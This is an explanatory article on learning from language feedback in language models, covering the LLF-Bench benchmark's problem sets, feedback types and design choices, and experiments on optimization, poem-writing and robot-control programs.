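# Learning from language feedback: can language models change their behaviour when told in words what they did wrong?

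## What learning from language feedback means

Learning from language feedback (LLF) is a machine learning setting in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, has to improve at a task by reading comments on its attempts, without seeing a score. A teacher explains in ordinary language what went wrong, what went right or what to try next. Today the agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to predict and produce the next word. People often correct these models this way, for example by asking for a larger title or pointing out that a function fails on an empty list. It is not obvious whether a correction will change the model's behaviour, or for how long.

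The setting comes from *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test problems from Microsoft Research and Stanford University. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) later defined it mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*.

### An agent, a world and a teacher

Cheng and colleagues describe an agent, a world and a teacher. The world is whatever the agent's actions affect, such as a robot arm, a film database or a blank page. The teacher sets the task in an instruction and then comments as the agent works. The teacher can be a person, a program that fills in templates, or another language model.

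Take a small case. The teacher asks a model for a haiku, three lines of five, seven and five syllables, and the model writes:

> Rain on the tin roof
> the old dog lifts his head and sighs
> then goes back to sleep

The second line has eight syllables. The teacher points this out and the model tries again. (Dropping the "the" at the start of the line would do it.)

The test software can still calculate a reward, which is a numerical score for the attempt, such as 1 if every line fits and 0 if any line does not. In LLF-Bench, the software returns such a reward after every action, but by convention the agent never sees it. Researchers add up the rewards afterwards to measure how well the agent did.

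### Scores, demonstrations and comments

In reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward and learns from it. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action, to make high-scoring actions more likely. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next words. The haiku above would earn a 0. That score doesn't show which line is wrong, or that the problem is the number of syllables rather than the content, so the agent has to try different poems and see how the score changes.

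Cheng and colleagues object that a reward reduces everything the teacher wants to convey to one number. The agent receives this number only after acting, so it must work out what the task is while learning how to do it. People who design rewards also often cannot foresee what an agent will do to maximise a reward, so they watch the agent, adjust the reward and train again.

In imitation learning, the teacher instead shows the correct action, which in this example would be a finished haiku. This makes clear what a good answer looks like, but somebody has to be able to produce one, and the learner isn't told which of the poem's properties mattered. Showing a robot the correct action may require remote-control equipment, whereas anybody can say "further to the left".

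Some comments contain much more information than others. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coffee. An agent told "This coffee is too hot for me" knows to lower the temperature, while an agent told "The temperature is not quite right" knows to change it but not whether to heat or cool. The haiku teacher can likewise say that line two has one syllable too many, or only that some line has the wrong length.

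Reinforcement learning is a special case of LLF, because a reward can be put into words. Cheng and colleagues show that any reinforcement learning problem can be written this way, with the instruction "Maximize the accumulated rewards" and comments that all read "You've received a reward of X". The LLF setting is therefore general, but learning in it isn't necessarily faster. If the teacher only announces scores, the agent needs exactly the same trial and error as before, so any speedup has to come from information in the comments beyond the score.

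Reinforcement learning can also solve some language feedback problems without any comments, though Cheng and colleagues expect it to do so inefficiently. If the instruction defines success, a capable model can judge whether its own attempt passes and use that judgement as the reward. For example, a model that counts syllables reliably could check its own haiku. Cheng and colleagues also concede that LLF looks harder than reinforcement learning at first, since the agent receives neither rewards nor correct actions and cannot use a comment it does not understand. They think this is why the setting drew little attention before large language models arrived.

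### Teachers and pupils before language models

Sorting comments by what they tell the learner is an idea from research on schools. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, reviewed more than a hundred publications on feedback "intended to modify [the learner's] thinking or behavior" to improve learning. She separates verification, the judgment that an answer is right or wrong, from elaboration, the information that helps the learner towards a right one. She found that researchers were converging on the view that good feedback needs both.

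The underlying evidence was much more mixed. About a third of the studies in two large meta-analyses found that feedback made learning worse. Some of the likely reasons concern motivation, such as grades that rank a pupil against classmates, and these have no clear counterpart in a language model. An experiment by Phye and Sanders seems more relevant. Students who received the correct answer did better on a retention test than students who received general advice, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a transfer test with new tasks. So, at least in people, a correction can be remembered without carrying over to new tasks.

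Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, brought this kind of teaching into machine learning. They first recorded how people do it, using 208 participants recruited online and grouped into pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. The teacher, who could see the values, watched and then sent chat messages. Each pair played ten rounds.

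Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds. They described the shapes in 34%, as in "I think Yellow is bad", and named a better move in only 6%, as in "Top left would have been better". They tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as their learners improved.

The researchers then built programs to take the learner's place. They treated the teacher's messages as evidence about a hidden reward, which they wrote as a weighted sum:

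R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists the features of taking action *a* in situation *s* (pink, yellow, square and so on), and *w* holds the weight of each feature. Only the teacher knows these weights. The program estimates how positive each message is and which features it is about, then adjusts *w* so that the weights explain the sentiment. It spreads the credit from "Good job" over everything the robot has just picked up, but applies "Yellow is bad" only to yellow.

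With live human teachers, the best of three such programs reached 42.8% of the highest possible score, against 44.3% for human learners. The people had some help because, unlike the programs, they could see their running score. When the researchers separately tested this program on one form of message at a time, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with suggestions of better moves.

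These programs understood very little English. The best one relied on hand-written patterns to recognise that "magenta" and "pink" meant the same shapes, and it would not have worked outside the game. A large language model already understands English, which supports Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the timing of their benchmark.

### Obeying a comment and learning from it

If the haiku teacher had said "delete the first word of line two", the model would have fixed that poem but might not have done any better on the next one. "Line two should have seven syllables" takes a little more work to apply, but it is useful for every haiku.

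Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, made this contrast precise with a game about picking mushrooms. A speaker who knows which mushrooms are good can give an instruction (take the spotted red one) or a description (blue ones are bad). The listener will then make *H* choices, of which the speaker can foresee only the first. The value of a remark is

(1/H) × (its value now) + (1 − 1/H) × (its average value in future situations).

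When *H* is 1, only the present counts, and in simulations a speaker who could give only instructions got the listener the best possible result. As *H* grew, descriptions produced better results than instructions. The paper's summary ends with the hope of a move from "agents that obey language to agents that learn from it".

In the haiku example, though, a model that already knows the 5-7-5 pattern learns nothing about haiku from being told that line two should have seven syllables. A more useful lesson could be that it miscounts and should check each line before submitting the poem. The comment doesn't state that lesson, so the model has to decide how broadly the comment applies, and it can apply it too narrowly or too broadly.

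*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two leading commercial models. Each had written a long explanation, and the user replied "be concise". One model produced a shorter version. The other said it would keep its responses concise but left the explanation unchanged, treating a comment on that text as an instruction for later responses. This single exchange doesn't measure how often this happens, but most people who use these systems will recognise it. Unless something saves the user's remark, the model's promise also lasts only until the conversation ends.

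### Criticism from outside and self-criticism

Learning from language feedback (LLF), as Cheng and colleagues define it, requires a teacher separate from the agent. A model can also criticise and revise its own draft, which is easy to confuse with LLF because the two look much the same in a transcript.

One difference is that the haiku teacher has counted the syllables correctly and the model has not. Information that the teacher has and the learner lacks is called privileged information, and it matters more than the teacher's general ability. Klissarov and colleagues use the same model as teacher and student, and give only the teacher access to the reference solution or the test results. A model that rereads its own haiku has no privileged information, so if it miscounted while writing, it may well miscount while checking. In their survey of the field, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*,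 Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this circularity the main challenge for self-critique, and note that no amount of self-critique will supply a fact the model lacks.

Missing information explains only part of why models fail to correct their own errors. A good part of the failure is that they don't use an ability they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. The blind-spot rate is roughly the share of errors that a model can catch when they come from elsewhere but misses in its own text. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open-source models, and adding the word "Wait" after the model's output cut it by 89.3%.

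Results on self-criticism are therefore weak evidence about LLF either way. A model may miss its own mistakes but respond very well when a teacher points them out, or it may improve its drafts unprompted but reject a teacher's corrections.

### Where the correction goes

If the model's next haiku is right, the correction may be in the current conversation, in a saved note, or in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. What counts as learning differs in each case.

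Within a conversation, the teacher's comment becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes again. This is called in-context updating. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may write eight syllables again in a new conversation. A better second draft is evidence of in-context updating, but some drafts will improve by luck, so the fair comparison is with a model that tries again without having seen the comment.

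A saved note carries the correction across that gap. After the session, the model or the software around it writes something like "haiku: count line two, it must have seven", and the system shows the model this note the next time it is asked for a haiku. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that works this way with its weights frozen. After each conversation, the agent receives a verdict and a correction and updates its "experience memory". The next conversation includes a reminder to search that memory before answering the customer. The developers forbid the agent to weaken any entry whose title begins "VERIFIED RULE" or to record a fee or rate that no tool result in the conversation supports.

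This kind of stored-text updating has worked if the model writes a better haiku tomorrow with the note in view. The note must also do no harm where it doesn't apply, such as in a verse form whose second line should have eight syllables. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested two memory methods on tasks that looked familiar but called for something different. Both methods retrieved some guidance in about nine cases out of ten, but one solved 49.8% of the tasks and the other 36.4%, so finding a note is evidently easier than using it well.

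Weight-based updating means training the model on the comment, or on the corrected poem, until its output probabilities change. The test is stricter because the model must write a better haiku later without the comment or a reminder in its prompt.

Tayal and colleagues similarly sort the field by when language is used and what it changes. Language can define the task before the agent starts (a grounding signal), change an answer while the model is working on it (deliberative feedback), or change the weights during training (a learning signal). In their example, a coding agent gets its goal from a written bug report and revises its patch in response to error messages from the tests. Developers later train the model on the record of its good and bad attempts. They sort by timing rather than by the source of the feedback because the same words can have quite different effects depending on when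 the model receives them.

In this scheme the LLF instruction is a grounding signal, and the teacher's comments can serve as either of the others. Saved notes fit less well. The survey classes them as deliberative feedback, which it describes as lasting for a single episode, "extendable via memory". But a note that is reloaded every day for a year has little in common with a comment that is lost when the context window closes, even though the model reads both in the same way. Tayal and colleagues call their scheme an organising lens and not a strict partition. Notes need a separate category when the question is whether corrections last. A model may correct its second draft perfectly without having anywhere to save notes, and retraining it on a thousand corrected haiku doesn't guarantee that it will respond to a teacher's comments in the current conversation.

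## How LLF-Bench is built

LLF-Bench contains eight sets of problems. In each, a program checks what the agent has done and gives feedback by filling in a sentence template, so an experiment needs neither a human teacher nor a second language model. Cheng and colleagues made four of the sets by adding written instructions and comments to older test environments.

### The eight problem sets

In the table below, "steps" means the maximum number of actions in an episode (one run at a task). The letters in the feedback column stand for types of comment: r is the score put into words, h is hindsight, f is future, p is positive and n is negative. For instance, hn is a comment on a past action that went badly.

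| Problem set | What the agent produces | Steps | Feedback supported | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | One option from a list | 1 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Finding the best option by trying them |
| Poem | Text | 1 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Keeping to exact numbers of lines and syllables |
| Movie recommendation | Text | 1 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Matching titles to a user's stated tastes |
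| Optimization | Numbers | 10 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Finding the lowest point of an unknown function |
| Parking | Throttle and steering values | 100 | r, hp, hn | Learning how the controls move a car |
| Gridworld | One of four directions | 20 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Finding a way through unfamiliar rooms |
| ALFWorld | Text commands | 100 | r, hp, hn, fp, fn | Doing household tasks in new houses |
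| Meta-World | A target position and gripper setting | 30 | r, hp, hn, fp | Handling objects with a robot arm |

In a bandit problem, each option gives rewards according to a rule that the agent cannot see. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) The agent has to try the options to find out which is best, but it loses reward whenever it picks a poor one. Regret measures how much reward the agent loses compared with picking the best option every time.

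The poem set includes the haiku, the five-line tanka (5-7-5-7-7) and any other syllable pattern a researcher specifies. The teacher counts syllables with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a machine-readable list of English pronunciations, and comments line by line.

For film recommendations, the program generates a user with preferences, such as a family-friendly comedy from the 1990s. The agent replies with a few titles. The teacher looks up each one in a film database and points out any preference it violates.

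In the optimization set, the agent proposes numbers *x* and tries to make a hidden function *f(x)* as small as possible. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 3)² + (x₂ + 1)².

At [0, 0] the function's slope is −6 in x₁ and +2 in x₂, so raising x₁ and lowering x₂ will both reduce the result. The teacher has the formula, so it can calculate these slopes. It then compares the agent's latest proposal with the previous one and puts the slopes and the comparison into words.

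The other four sets involve moving around or handling things. In the parking task, the agent steers a car into a given space, and the teacher comments on its distance from the space and on any collisions. In gridworld, the agent walks between rooms in search of a treasure. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, where the agent types commands such as "open drawer 1". The task and the house can change with each episode. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing a puck or pressing a button. In the original version, the agent controls the arm's force from moment to moment, but in LLF-Bench it chooses a target position and a built-in controller moves the arm there. This makes the tasks shorter and closer to how factories use such arms.

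The teacher always has some privileged information. In gridworld it has the map, in ALFWorld it has a sequence of actions that completes the task, and in the poem set it has little more than a reliable syllable count. This information also limits what the teacher can comment on. The parking teacher uses the car's distance to the goal, which is enough to judge the last action but not to determine which way to turn the wheel next. That may be why the parking set doesn't support suggestions.

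Cheng and colleagues explain on the project's GitHub page that a person who reads a task's instruction and watches what happens should be able to tell when the agent has succeeded, but the instruction alone should not be enough to work out the best way to do the task. Gridworld fits this principle well, since a person can recognise the treasure but has no way of knowing in advance which door leads to it.

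The poem set fits it less well. The rules of a haiku are complete, so a model that counts syllables reliably can write a correct one at the first attempt and has nothing to learn. The same goes for film recommendations if the model knows enough about films. In these two sets the comments mostly make up for gaps in the model's knowledge or skill, so a stronger model will need them less. But even a stronger model can't know in advance where the treasure is on a random map.

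### Instructions and comments

LLF-Bench has three types of instruction. The basic one, which is the default, gives the goal, the meaning of the available actions and the reply format. The complete one adds enough information for a literate person to work out the best policy. The practical one adds comments on actions already taken to the basic instruction. In gridworld, a basic instruction could ask the agent to find the treasure by going north, south, east or west. A complete one could add directions to the treasure, and a practical one could add that going north from the first room was a mistake.

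Only the bandit and gridworld sets offer all three instructions. This is a pity, because the complete instruction is a useful control. If an agent cannot reach the treasure even with directions, its failure under the basic instruction is little evidence about how it handles feedback. The practical instruction is also useful, because it lets the agent learn from comments without first deciding which actions to try.

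The comments come in five basic types, which Cheng and colleagues call atomic. Suppose the agent starts in a hall with doors to the north and east, and the treasure is two rooms to the east. The agent goes north into a pantry, which has doors to the south and west. The example sentences here are illustrations, not quotations from LLF-Bench.

| Type | What it contains | Example after the move north |
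| --- | --- | --- |
| r (reward) | The score in words | "You received a reward of 0." |
| hn (hindsight negative) | Why a past action was bad | "Going north was a mistake, because it took you away from the treasure." |
| hp (hindsight positive) | Why a past action was good | If the agent had gone east: "Going east was right, because it brought you closer to the treasure." |
| fp (future positive) | An action to take | "Go south next." |
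| fn (future negative) | An action to avoid | "Don't go west next." |

These types follow Shute's work on feedback in schools. The r comment only verifies, in her terms, and the other four elaborate.

Cheng and colleagues also match their feedback types to the chat messages in Sumers, Ho and colleagues' robot game, pairing praise and criticism with r, descriptions with the hindsight types, and suggestions of better moves with the future types. The match seems loose for descriptions. "Yellow is bad" applies to every yellow shape the robot meets, whereas a hindsight comment explains one past action. A remark such as "the treasure is never next to a kitchen" could help an agent on many later maps, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types. This matters because Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues found that general descriptions were the most valuable kind of comment when the listener still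 had many choices to make.

Researchers can combine the types as they like. There are also three ready-made settings:

- **All (a)**, the default, includes every type that the problem set supports.
- **Mixed (m)** picks a random selection of types at each step.
- **None (n)** switches the comments off.

The mixed setting is closest to how a human teacher gives feedback, sometimes explaining a mistake and sometimes just suggesting a better move. Cheng and colleagues describe the setting without comments as a debugging aid, but researchers also need it to compare with the other settings.

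### One episode

LLF-Bench uses the format of OpenAI Gym, a standard way of connecting reinforcement learning agents to test environments. The researcher's program calls three functions: `make` creates the problem and sets the types of instruction and feedback, `reset` starts an episode, and `step` carries out one action and returns the result.

In the example above, "reset" puts the agent in the hall and returns the instruction and a description of the room and its doors. There is no comment yet because the agent hasn't done anything. The agent then chooses north. "Step" moves it to the pantry and returns the teacher's comment, a reward of 0 and a description of the pantry. The researcher's program adds the 0 to a running total and passes only the description and the comment to the agent.

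The comment includes "Go south next", so the agent goes back to the hall. It gets another comment there, goes east twice and finds the treasure. The last step returns a reward of 1 and a flag showing that the agent has solved the task. If the agent had not found the treasure after 20 moves, the episode would have ended with a different flag and a total reward of 0.

Researchers don't have to hide the reward from the agent, so they can also use the same problems for ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Cheng and colleagues, the instruction normally appears only at "reset" and comments only after a "step", so the agent's own software has to keep a record of the conversation. Their simple agents add each new observation and comment to the text that the model reads before it acts, so any learning is in-context updating.

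For gridworld, ALFWorld and Meta-World, the scores on the project's page are success rates. In gridworld, an agent that follows the teacher's directions and finishes in four moves scores the same as one that finds the treasure by chance on its nineteenth. The main argument for language feedback is that it speeds up learning, so researchers should also report how many moves the agent needed on these sets.

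The bandit, poem and film sets work differently because each episode is a single action. An agent can only show learning over repeated attempts, and the hidden settings have to stay the same between them. For example, learning that the third option gives the highest reward doesn't help if the next reset moves that reward to the first option.

### Guards against memorised prompts

Language models can respond quite differently to two sentences that mean the same thing, so a developer can try many prompts and keep the one that works best on a particular test. The result then depends on the developer's search for a prompt as much as on the agent's ability to learn.

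In much research on language model agents, the developer writes the task description. Nie and colleagues, who include four of LLF-Bench's five creators, did this in their experiments. In their prompt for the optimization task, they told the model to incorporate the teacher's suggestion. For the poem task, they prompted one model to write advice for another and hinted that step-by-step advice might be very helpful.

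In LLF-Bench, the task instruction is part of the environment. The same agent is supposed to write poems, park a car and control a robot arm without a special prompt for each task. This is meant to prevent a good score that comes from a developer's hand-written description of one task. However, developers can still read the instructions and design an agent around them, and Cheng and colleagues can only recommend that they don't.

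Cheng and colleagues also varied the wording. For each problem, they prepared about 4 to 20 paraphrases of every instruction and every type of comment, some written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. When a researcher turns on randomisation, the software picks among them, so "Go south next" might become "South would be a good choice now". An agent therefore can't succeed by handling only one phrasing, but it could still succeed by recognising the templates without understanding them. A short program could match twenty sentence patterns, and since the code is public, newer models may have seen them in training.

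Paraphrasing does not prevent an agent from memorising solutions, such as "always pick the third option" or "go east twice". To counter this, the bandit set shuffles the order of the options at each "reset", and gridworld changes which rooms connect. The film set invents a new user, and ALFWorld can provide a new house. To do well consistently, an agent has to use information from the current problem, though it may get that information from the room descriptions rather than from the teacher.

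One problem in LLF-Bench's optimization set seems to be solvable without using the feedback. In early tests, Nie and colleagues found that models quickly guessed [0, 0] whatever the function was, so they ran their experiments on four functions whose lowest point is somewhere else. LLF-Bench has eight functions, and one of them, the Bohachevsky function, has its lowest point at exactly [0, 0], so that guess solves it. Moving each function by a random amount at every "reset" would fix this.

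Putting the instruction in the environment also has a drawback, because a bad instruction affects everyone who uses the benchmark. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) presents a system in which a language model improves a program by rewriting it in response to feedback. The researchers used it to write controllers for the Meta-World tasks Reach, Push and Pick-place. They found that LLF-Bench's instructions explained the robot's actions but identified the task only by its name. They thought that, except for Reach, the name was too vague for even a person to make sense of the robot's readings.

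They added one line stating the goal of each of the other two tasks, such as pushing a puck to a goal position. Without that line, none of the language model methods they tried worked. The original tasks clearly violate the benchmark's own principle that a person should be able to tell from the instruction and the observations when the agent has succeeded. Low scores on these tasks may therefore reflect missing information about the goal, not an inability to learn from comments.

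### Template comments and human comments

Template comments cost almost nothing, and a researcher who fixes the random seed can repeat an experiment with the same map and the same wording. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with MINT, a benchmark in which a language model writes the feedback. They object that this costs more, adds variation to the results and makes it hard to represent the many ways in which people give feedback. Templates deal well with cost and variation. (The film set may be an exception on repeatability, since it relies on an outside online database that could change.)

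But templates don't represent people any better. The human teachers in Sumers, Ho and colleagues' game rarely suggested a better move, whereas LLF-Bench's default setting includes suggestions wherever the problem set supports them. Human teachers also forget to comment, change their minds and complain without being able to say what they want instead. An agent that does well with LLF-Bench's teacher could still work poorly with a person.

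The program also works from the actual map or formula, so its comments are accurate. An agent that trusts every comment will therefore do well, and LLF-Bench can't distinguish it from an agent that would notice a mistaken one. Syllable counts are a partial exception, because people disagree about words such as "fire", but the same dictionary determines both the comment and the score, so the agent gains nothing by disputing the comment.

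A suggestion can also make the task too easy. An agent can follow an instruction like "Go south next" with very little learning. Meta-World's suggestions include the coordinates the arm should move to, and an agent can copy them into its next action.

*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* includes an example of the difference. On one task, the robot had to pick up a puck and carry it to a goal. By the fifth round of feedback, the model had written a program that moved the gripped puck towards three fixed coordinates, with a note in the code that this was the suggested position. By the tenth round, the program read the goal's position from the robot's observations. It still failed, and needed a few more rounds to get the gripper right, but only this later approach could work with the goal in a different place. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* also reports tests of the programs from ten starting positions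 not used in training. Such a test, which LLF-Bench doesn't require, is a much better check on learning than success in an episode where the teacher is still giving directions.

Success within an episode doesn't show retention either, and LLF-Bench includes no later test without the comments. Researchers could build one from its existing parts by letting an agent explore a map with comments, deleting the conversation, and then reusing the seed to test the agent on the same map with comments off. An agent that had saved a note or updated its weights might go straight to the treasure, while one that relied on the conversation would have to start again. Testing the agent on a new map would show whether it had learned anything more general.

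### What to compare a score with

An agent can score highly with comments without having learned from them. In gridworld, for example, it can find the treasure by trying doors and remembering where it has been. As a made-up example, an agent might succeed on 60 of 100 maps without comments, 65 with comments that only put the score into words, and 95 with all types of comment. The comments would then account for a gain of 35 maps, 30 of them from information beyond the score. If the same agent had succeeded on 93 maps without comments, its 95 would be little evidence that it learned from the comments.

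Cheng and colleagues have since added their own comparison to the project's page, with results last updated in 2024. They call performance with all feedback types the "skyline", because this feedback typically contains everything needed for a near-optimal solution. Their "baseline" agents receive only the reward in words and the hindsight comments. The page otherwise shows few changes since the paper. A copy from April 2025 lists the last code update as March 2025. It mentions neither new problem sets nor the questions from the teacher that Cheng and colleagues had considered adding as another type of feedback.

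The gap between skyline and baseline measures the value of suggestions. It doesn't measure what language adds to a score, because the baseline agents also get explanations of what they did right and wrong. Measuring that requires also running the reward-only and no-feedback settings, which LLF-Bench provides. The skyline and baseline settings are identical for parking, which supports only the three feedback types in the baseline.

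## What agents have achieved on LLF-Bench tasks

Cheng and colleagues released LLF-Bench in December 2023 without scores for any agent, so other researchers had nothing to compare their own agents with.

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues updated the project's page with scores for simple agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and other models of the time. They ran the two OpenAI models for ten episodes on each problem set except ALFWorld, where they used 50 because episodes vary so much. If an agent succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate over ten episodes is about 16 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such agents is about 22 points. Ten episodes can therefore separate an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but they can't rank agents whose success rates are closer.

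Two papers by some of the same researchers are more informative because they compared how models performed when given different kinds of information. Both used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models, which newer models have long surpassed, so the performance levels they found are out of date. The comparisons may hold up better, though nobody seems to have repeated them with current models.

### Finding the lowest point of a function

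Nie and colleagues ran their experiments between June and September 2023, and both of their tasks are now in LLF-Bench. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 looked for the lowest point of a hidden function. Each run allowed ten guesses, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs and four functions.

The prompt always listed the model's earlier guesses and the value each produced, which was its score. The researchers varied what else the model received. The function (x₁ − 3)² + (x₂ + 1)² from the previous section has a value of 10 at [0, 0], with slopes of −6 in x₁ and +2 in x₂.

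- **No feedback:** the model sees only that [0, 0] gave 10.
- **Non-directional feedback:** the model also learns that x₁ is the number to change, but not whether to raise or lower it.
- **Directional feedback:** the model also receives the slopes, which show that it should raise x₁ and lower x₂.

Nie and colleagues measured regret in two ways. Simple regret is the difference between the value of the last guess and the lowest possible value. Cumulative regret adds up this difference for every guess, so it also depends on how quickly the model improved. If a model tries [0, 0], [1, 0] and [2, −1] on the function above, it gets 10, 5 and 1. The lowest possible value is 0, so its simple regret is 1 and its cumulative regret is 16.

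When given only scores, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, whereas GPT-4 could use its earlier guesses to make gradually better ones. Both models did better with feedback, and GPT-4 could gain more from it, even when it contained less information. Nie and colleagues graph these results but don't list exact values.

With feedback, the models' final answers were about as good as those of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that moves by a fixed fraction of the slope at each step. This is a modest achievement, since a few lines of ordinary code can use the same slopes. GPT-4's final answer was further from the lowest point than GPT-3.5's. The researchers suggest this is because each model chose its own step size and had only ten steps.

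Still, the experiment measures the effect of adding a comment to a score, unlike Cheng and colleagues' own comparison of "skyline" and "baseline" agents. The measurement is imperfect because only the prompts with feedback contained the line about incorporating the teacher's suggestion.

Nie and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher with the model itself. They showed the model its past guesses and scores, asked how it should change the input to have a greater effect on the output, and gave it the answer as feedback. This synthetic feedback worked less well than real directional feedback but clearly better than none, even though it drew only on scores the model could already see. Some of the benefit of feedback may therefore come from getting the model to use information it already has.

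### Writing instructions for a poet

The second task was to write poems whose lines all had 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables. One model wrote the poem, and a second model, the optimizer, tried to improve the first model's instructions. The first model never saw its earlier poems or the teacher's comments, so it could improve only if the optimizer turned those comments into useful instructions. The directional comments gave the number of syllables in each line and whether to add or remove some. The score was the share of lines with the right length.

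After each attempt, the optimizer proposed a new instruction, and the software kept it only if it scored at least as well as the old one. Over ten rounds, this reliably improved the poems on all four tasks. The poems didn't improve as steadily with Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes notes on its failures and reads them before trying again.

This comparison is weaker evidence about language feedback than the one with functions. The rule for keeping instructions uses the numerical reward, which an LLF agent isn't supposed to see, and discards any change that makes the score worse. Reflexion has no such rule. Even an optimizer that wrote random advice could avoid getting worse this way, so part of the advantage over Reflexion probably comes from using the scores.

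### Rewriting a robot's control program

After each episode of the Meta-World experiment in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, the language model rewrites the Python program that controls the robot arm. Whatever the model learns has to be written into the code, so this is a case of stored-text updating.

The system has two parts. Trace is a software library that records a program's operations, with their inputs and results, in an execution trace. OptoPrime, the optimizer, puts the trace and the feedback into a prompt and asks a language model for better code.

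The paper illustrates the trace with a small calculation. The input x is −1, and a step described only as "negative scaling" turns it into 2. The next step adds 1 to get 3, and the last multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The feedback is "Output should be larger." This comment alone doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower x. With the trace, a model can work out that lowering x will raise the other numbers. For example, if the scaling multiplies by −2, changing x to −2 gives 4, then 5, and an output of 20.

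The researchers tested this idea on 30 randomly generated problems of the same kind, where the comments gave only the direction in which the output should move. When given the trace, OptoPrime did as well as Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks, but it struggled without the trace.

A robot's program has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it runs again at every move. If the gripper closes in the wrong place on the sixth move, the program may have mishandled an earlier sensor reading. One episode produced a trace of around 30 operations for the model to read. The trace included the sensor readings before each move, the action the program chose and the teacher's comment on the result.

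The robot experiments used GPT-4-0125-Preview, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, on Reach, Push and Pick-place. The program controlling the robot arm initially returned four zeros. In each of 30 rounds, the program ran for up to ten moves from the same starting position and the model then rewrote it once, so a run used at most 300 moves. LLF-Bench's built-in expert programs needed no more than ten moves per episode. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds.

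### The comparison with OPRO

The researchers mainly compared Trace with OPRO, an earlier method that prompts a language model with its past solutions and their scores to produce a better one. The original OPRO would not have received the teacher's comments, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers added the comments from every move to the final result that OPRO received. OptoPrime's feedback contained only the total reward and whether the episode had succeeded, while the comments were in the trace. Both methods therefore received the same comments, but only OptoPrime's input showed which part of the program each comment concerned.

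OptoPrime did best overall, especially when it also had a memory of up to ten earlier attempts. OPRO solved Reach early but got worse as it kept rewriting the program. On Push, OPRO did about as well as OptoPrime without memory.

The paper plots success rates as curves averaged over the ten seeds, which can be misleading. On Push and Pick-place, a run often ended with a program that worked either nearly every time or almost never. A hypothetical average of 60% would then mean that about six in ten runs had found a working program, not that a typical program succeeded 60% of the time. The researchers suggest reading the curves as a rough measure of how long it takes to find a program that works.

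OPRO may have been at a disadvantage because it could produce only one candidate solution per round, while the original version produces about ten. Its thirty rounds were therefore equivalent to about three of the original. However, the researchers report that OPRO didn't improve in their experiments even when they let it process much more text, so extra attempts might not have changed the result.

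They also ran OptoPrime with the trace hidden. It became much worse and less stable, which they take as confirmation that the trace caused its success. But OptoPrime got the teacher's comments through the trace, so hiding the trace would seem to remove most of the comments too, and this test can't separate the effects of the trace and the comments. Otherwise I would normally count it as stronger evidence than the comparison with a different method. OPRO is the better comparison here, despite its other differences, because it had the comments without the trace.

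The experiment supports the claim that a model makes better use of comments when it can connect them to its own actions. It doesn't measure how much the teacher's comments themselves helped, because no method was run with the trace but without the comments. A model might have written a working program from the trace, the goal and the final score, though it would probably have needed more rounds.

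### Later uses of the benchmark

There appear to be no published scores across LLF-Bench for models released in 2025 or 2026, and most of the current evidence on the question it defined comes from elsewhere. Its creators have also moved to other tests. Three of them worked on the mathematical theory of LLF by Xu and colleagues, who tested their learning method, HELiX, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper.

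In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) borrowed LLF-Bench's distinction between comments on past and future actions, along with its comment templates for ALFWorld. They trained a decision transformer, which predicts the next action from a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. They added comments to this record, generating them by comparing each action with the choice of an expert that had privileged information.

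Agents trained without comments scored an average of 37.95% across four environments. Training with both types of comment raised this to 47.81%, and using GPT-4 to vary the wording raised it to 57.95%. So varied wording added about as much as the comments had. LLF-Bench uses paraphrases as a safeguard in testing, and they therefore seem useful in training too.

These agents also received rewards, so this isn't LLF in the strict sense. Only one of the four environments used LLF-Bench's templates. Comments about the future were based on the expert's next action, so part of the gain may come from agents learning to follow directions, which is useful but easier than learning the task.

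Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, work on film recommendation and poems with fixed rules, two kinds of problem also in LLF-Bench. Their algorithm, TRACE (unrelated to the Trace library), keeps a list of the user's requirements outside the conversation and tests each new one before relying on it.

Suppose the algorithm recommends several films from the 1980s to test whether the user wants films from that decade. If the user replies "I wanted something from the 90s", the algorithm drops the 1980s and can test the 1990s next. If the user replies "I wanted a comedy", the reply doesn't contradict the 1980s but suggests another requirement to test. The algorithm adds a requirement to the list only after several recommendations have produced no contradiction.

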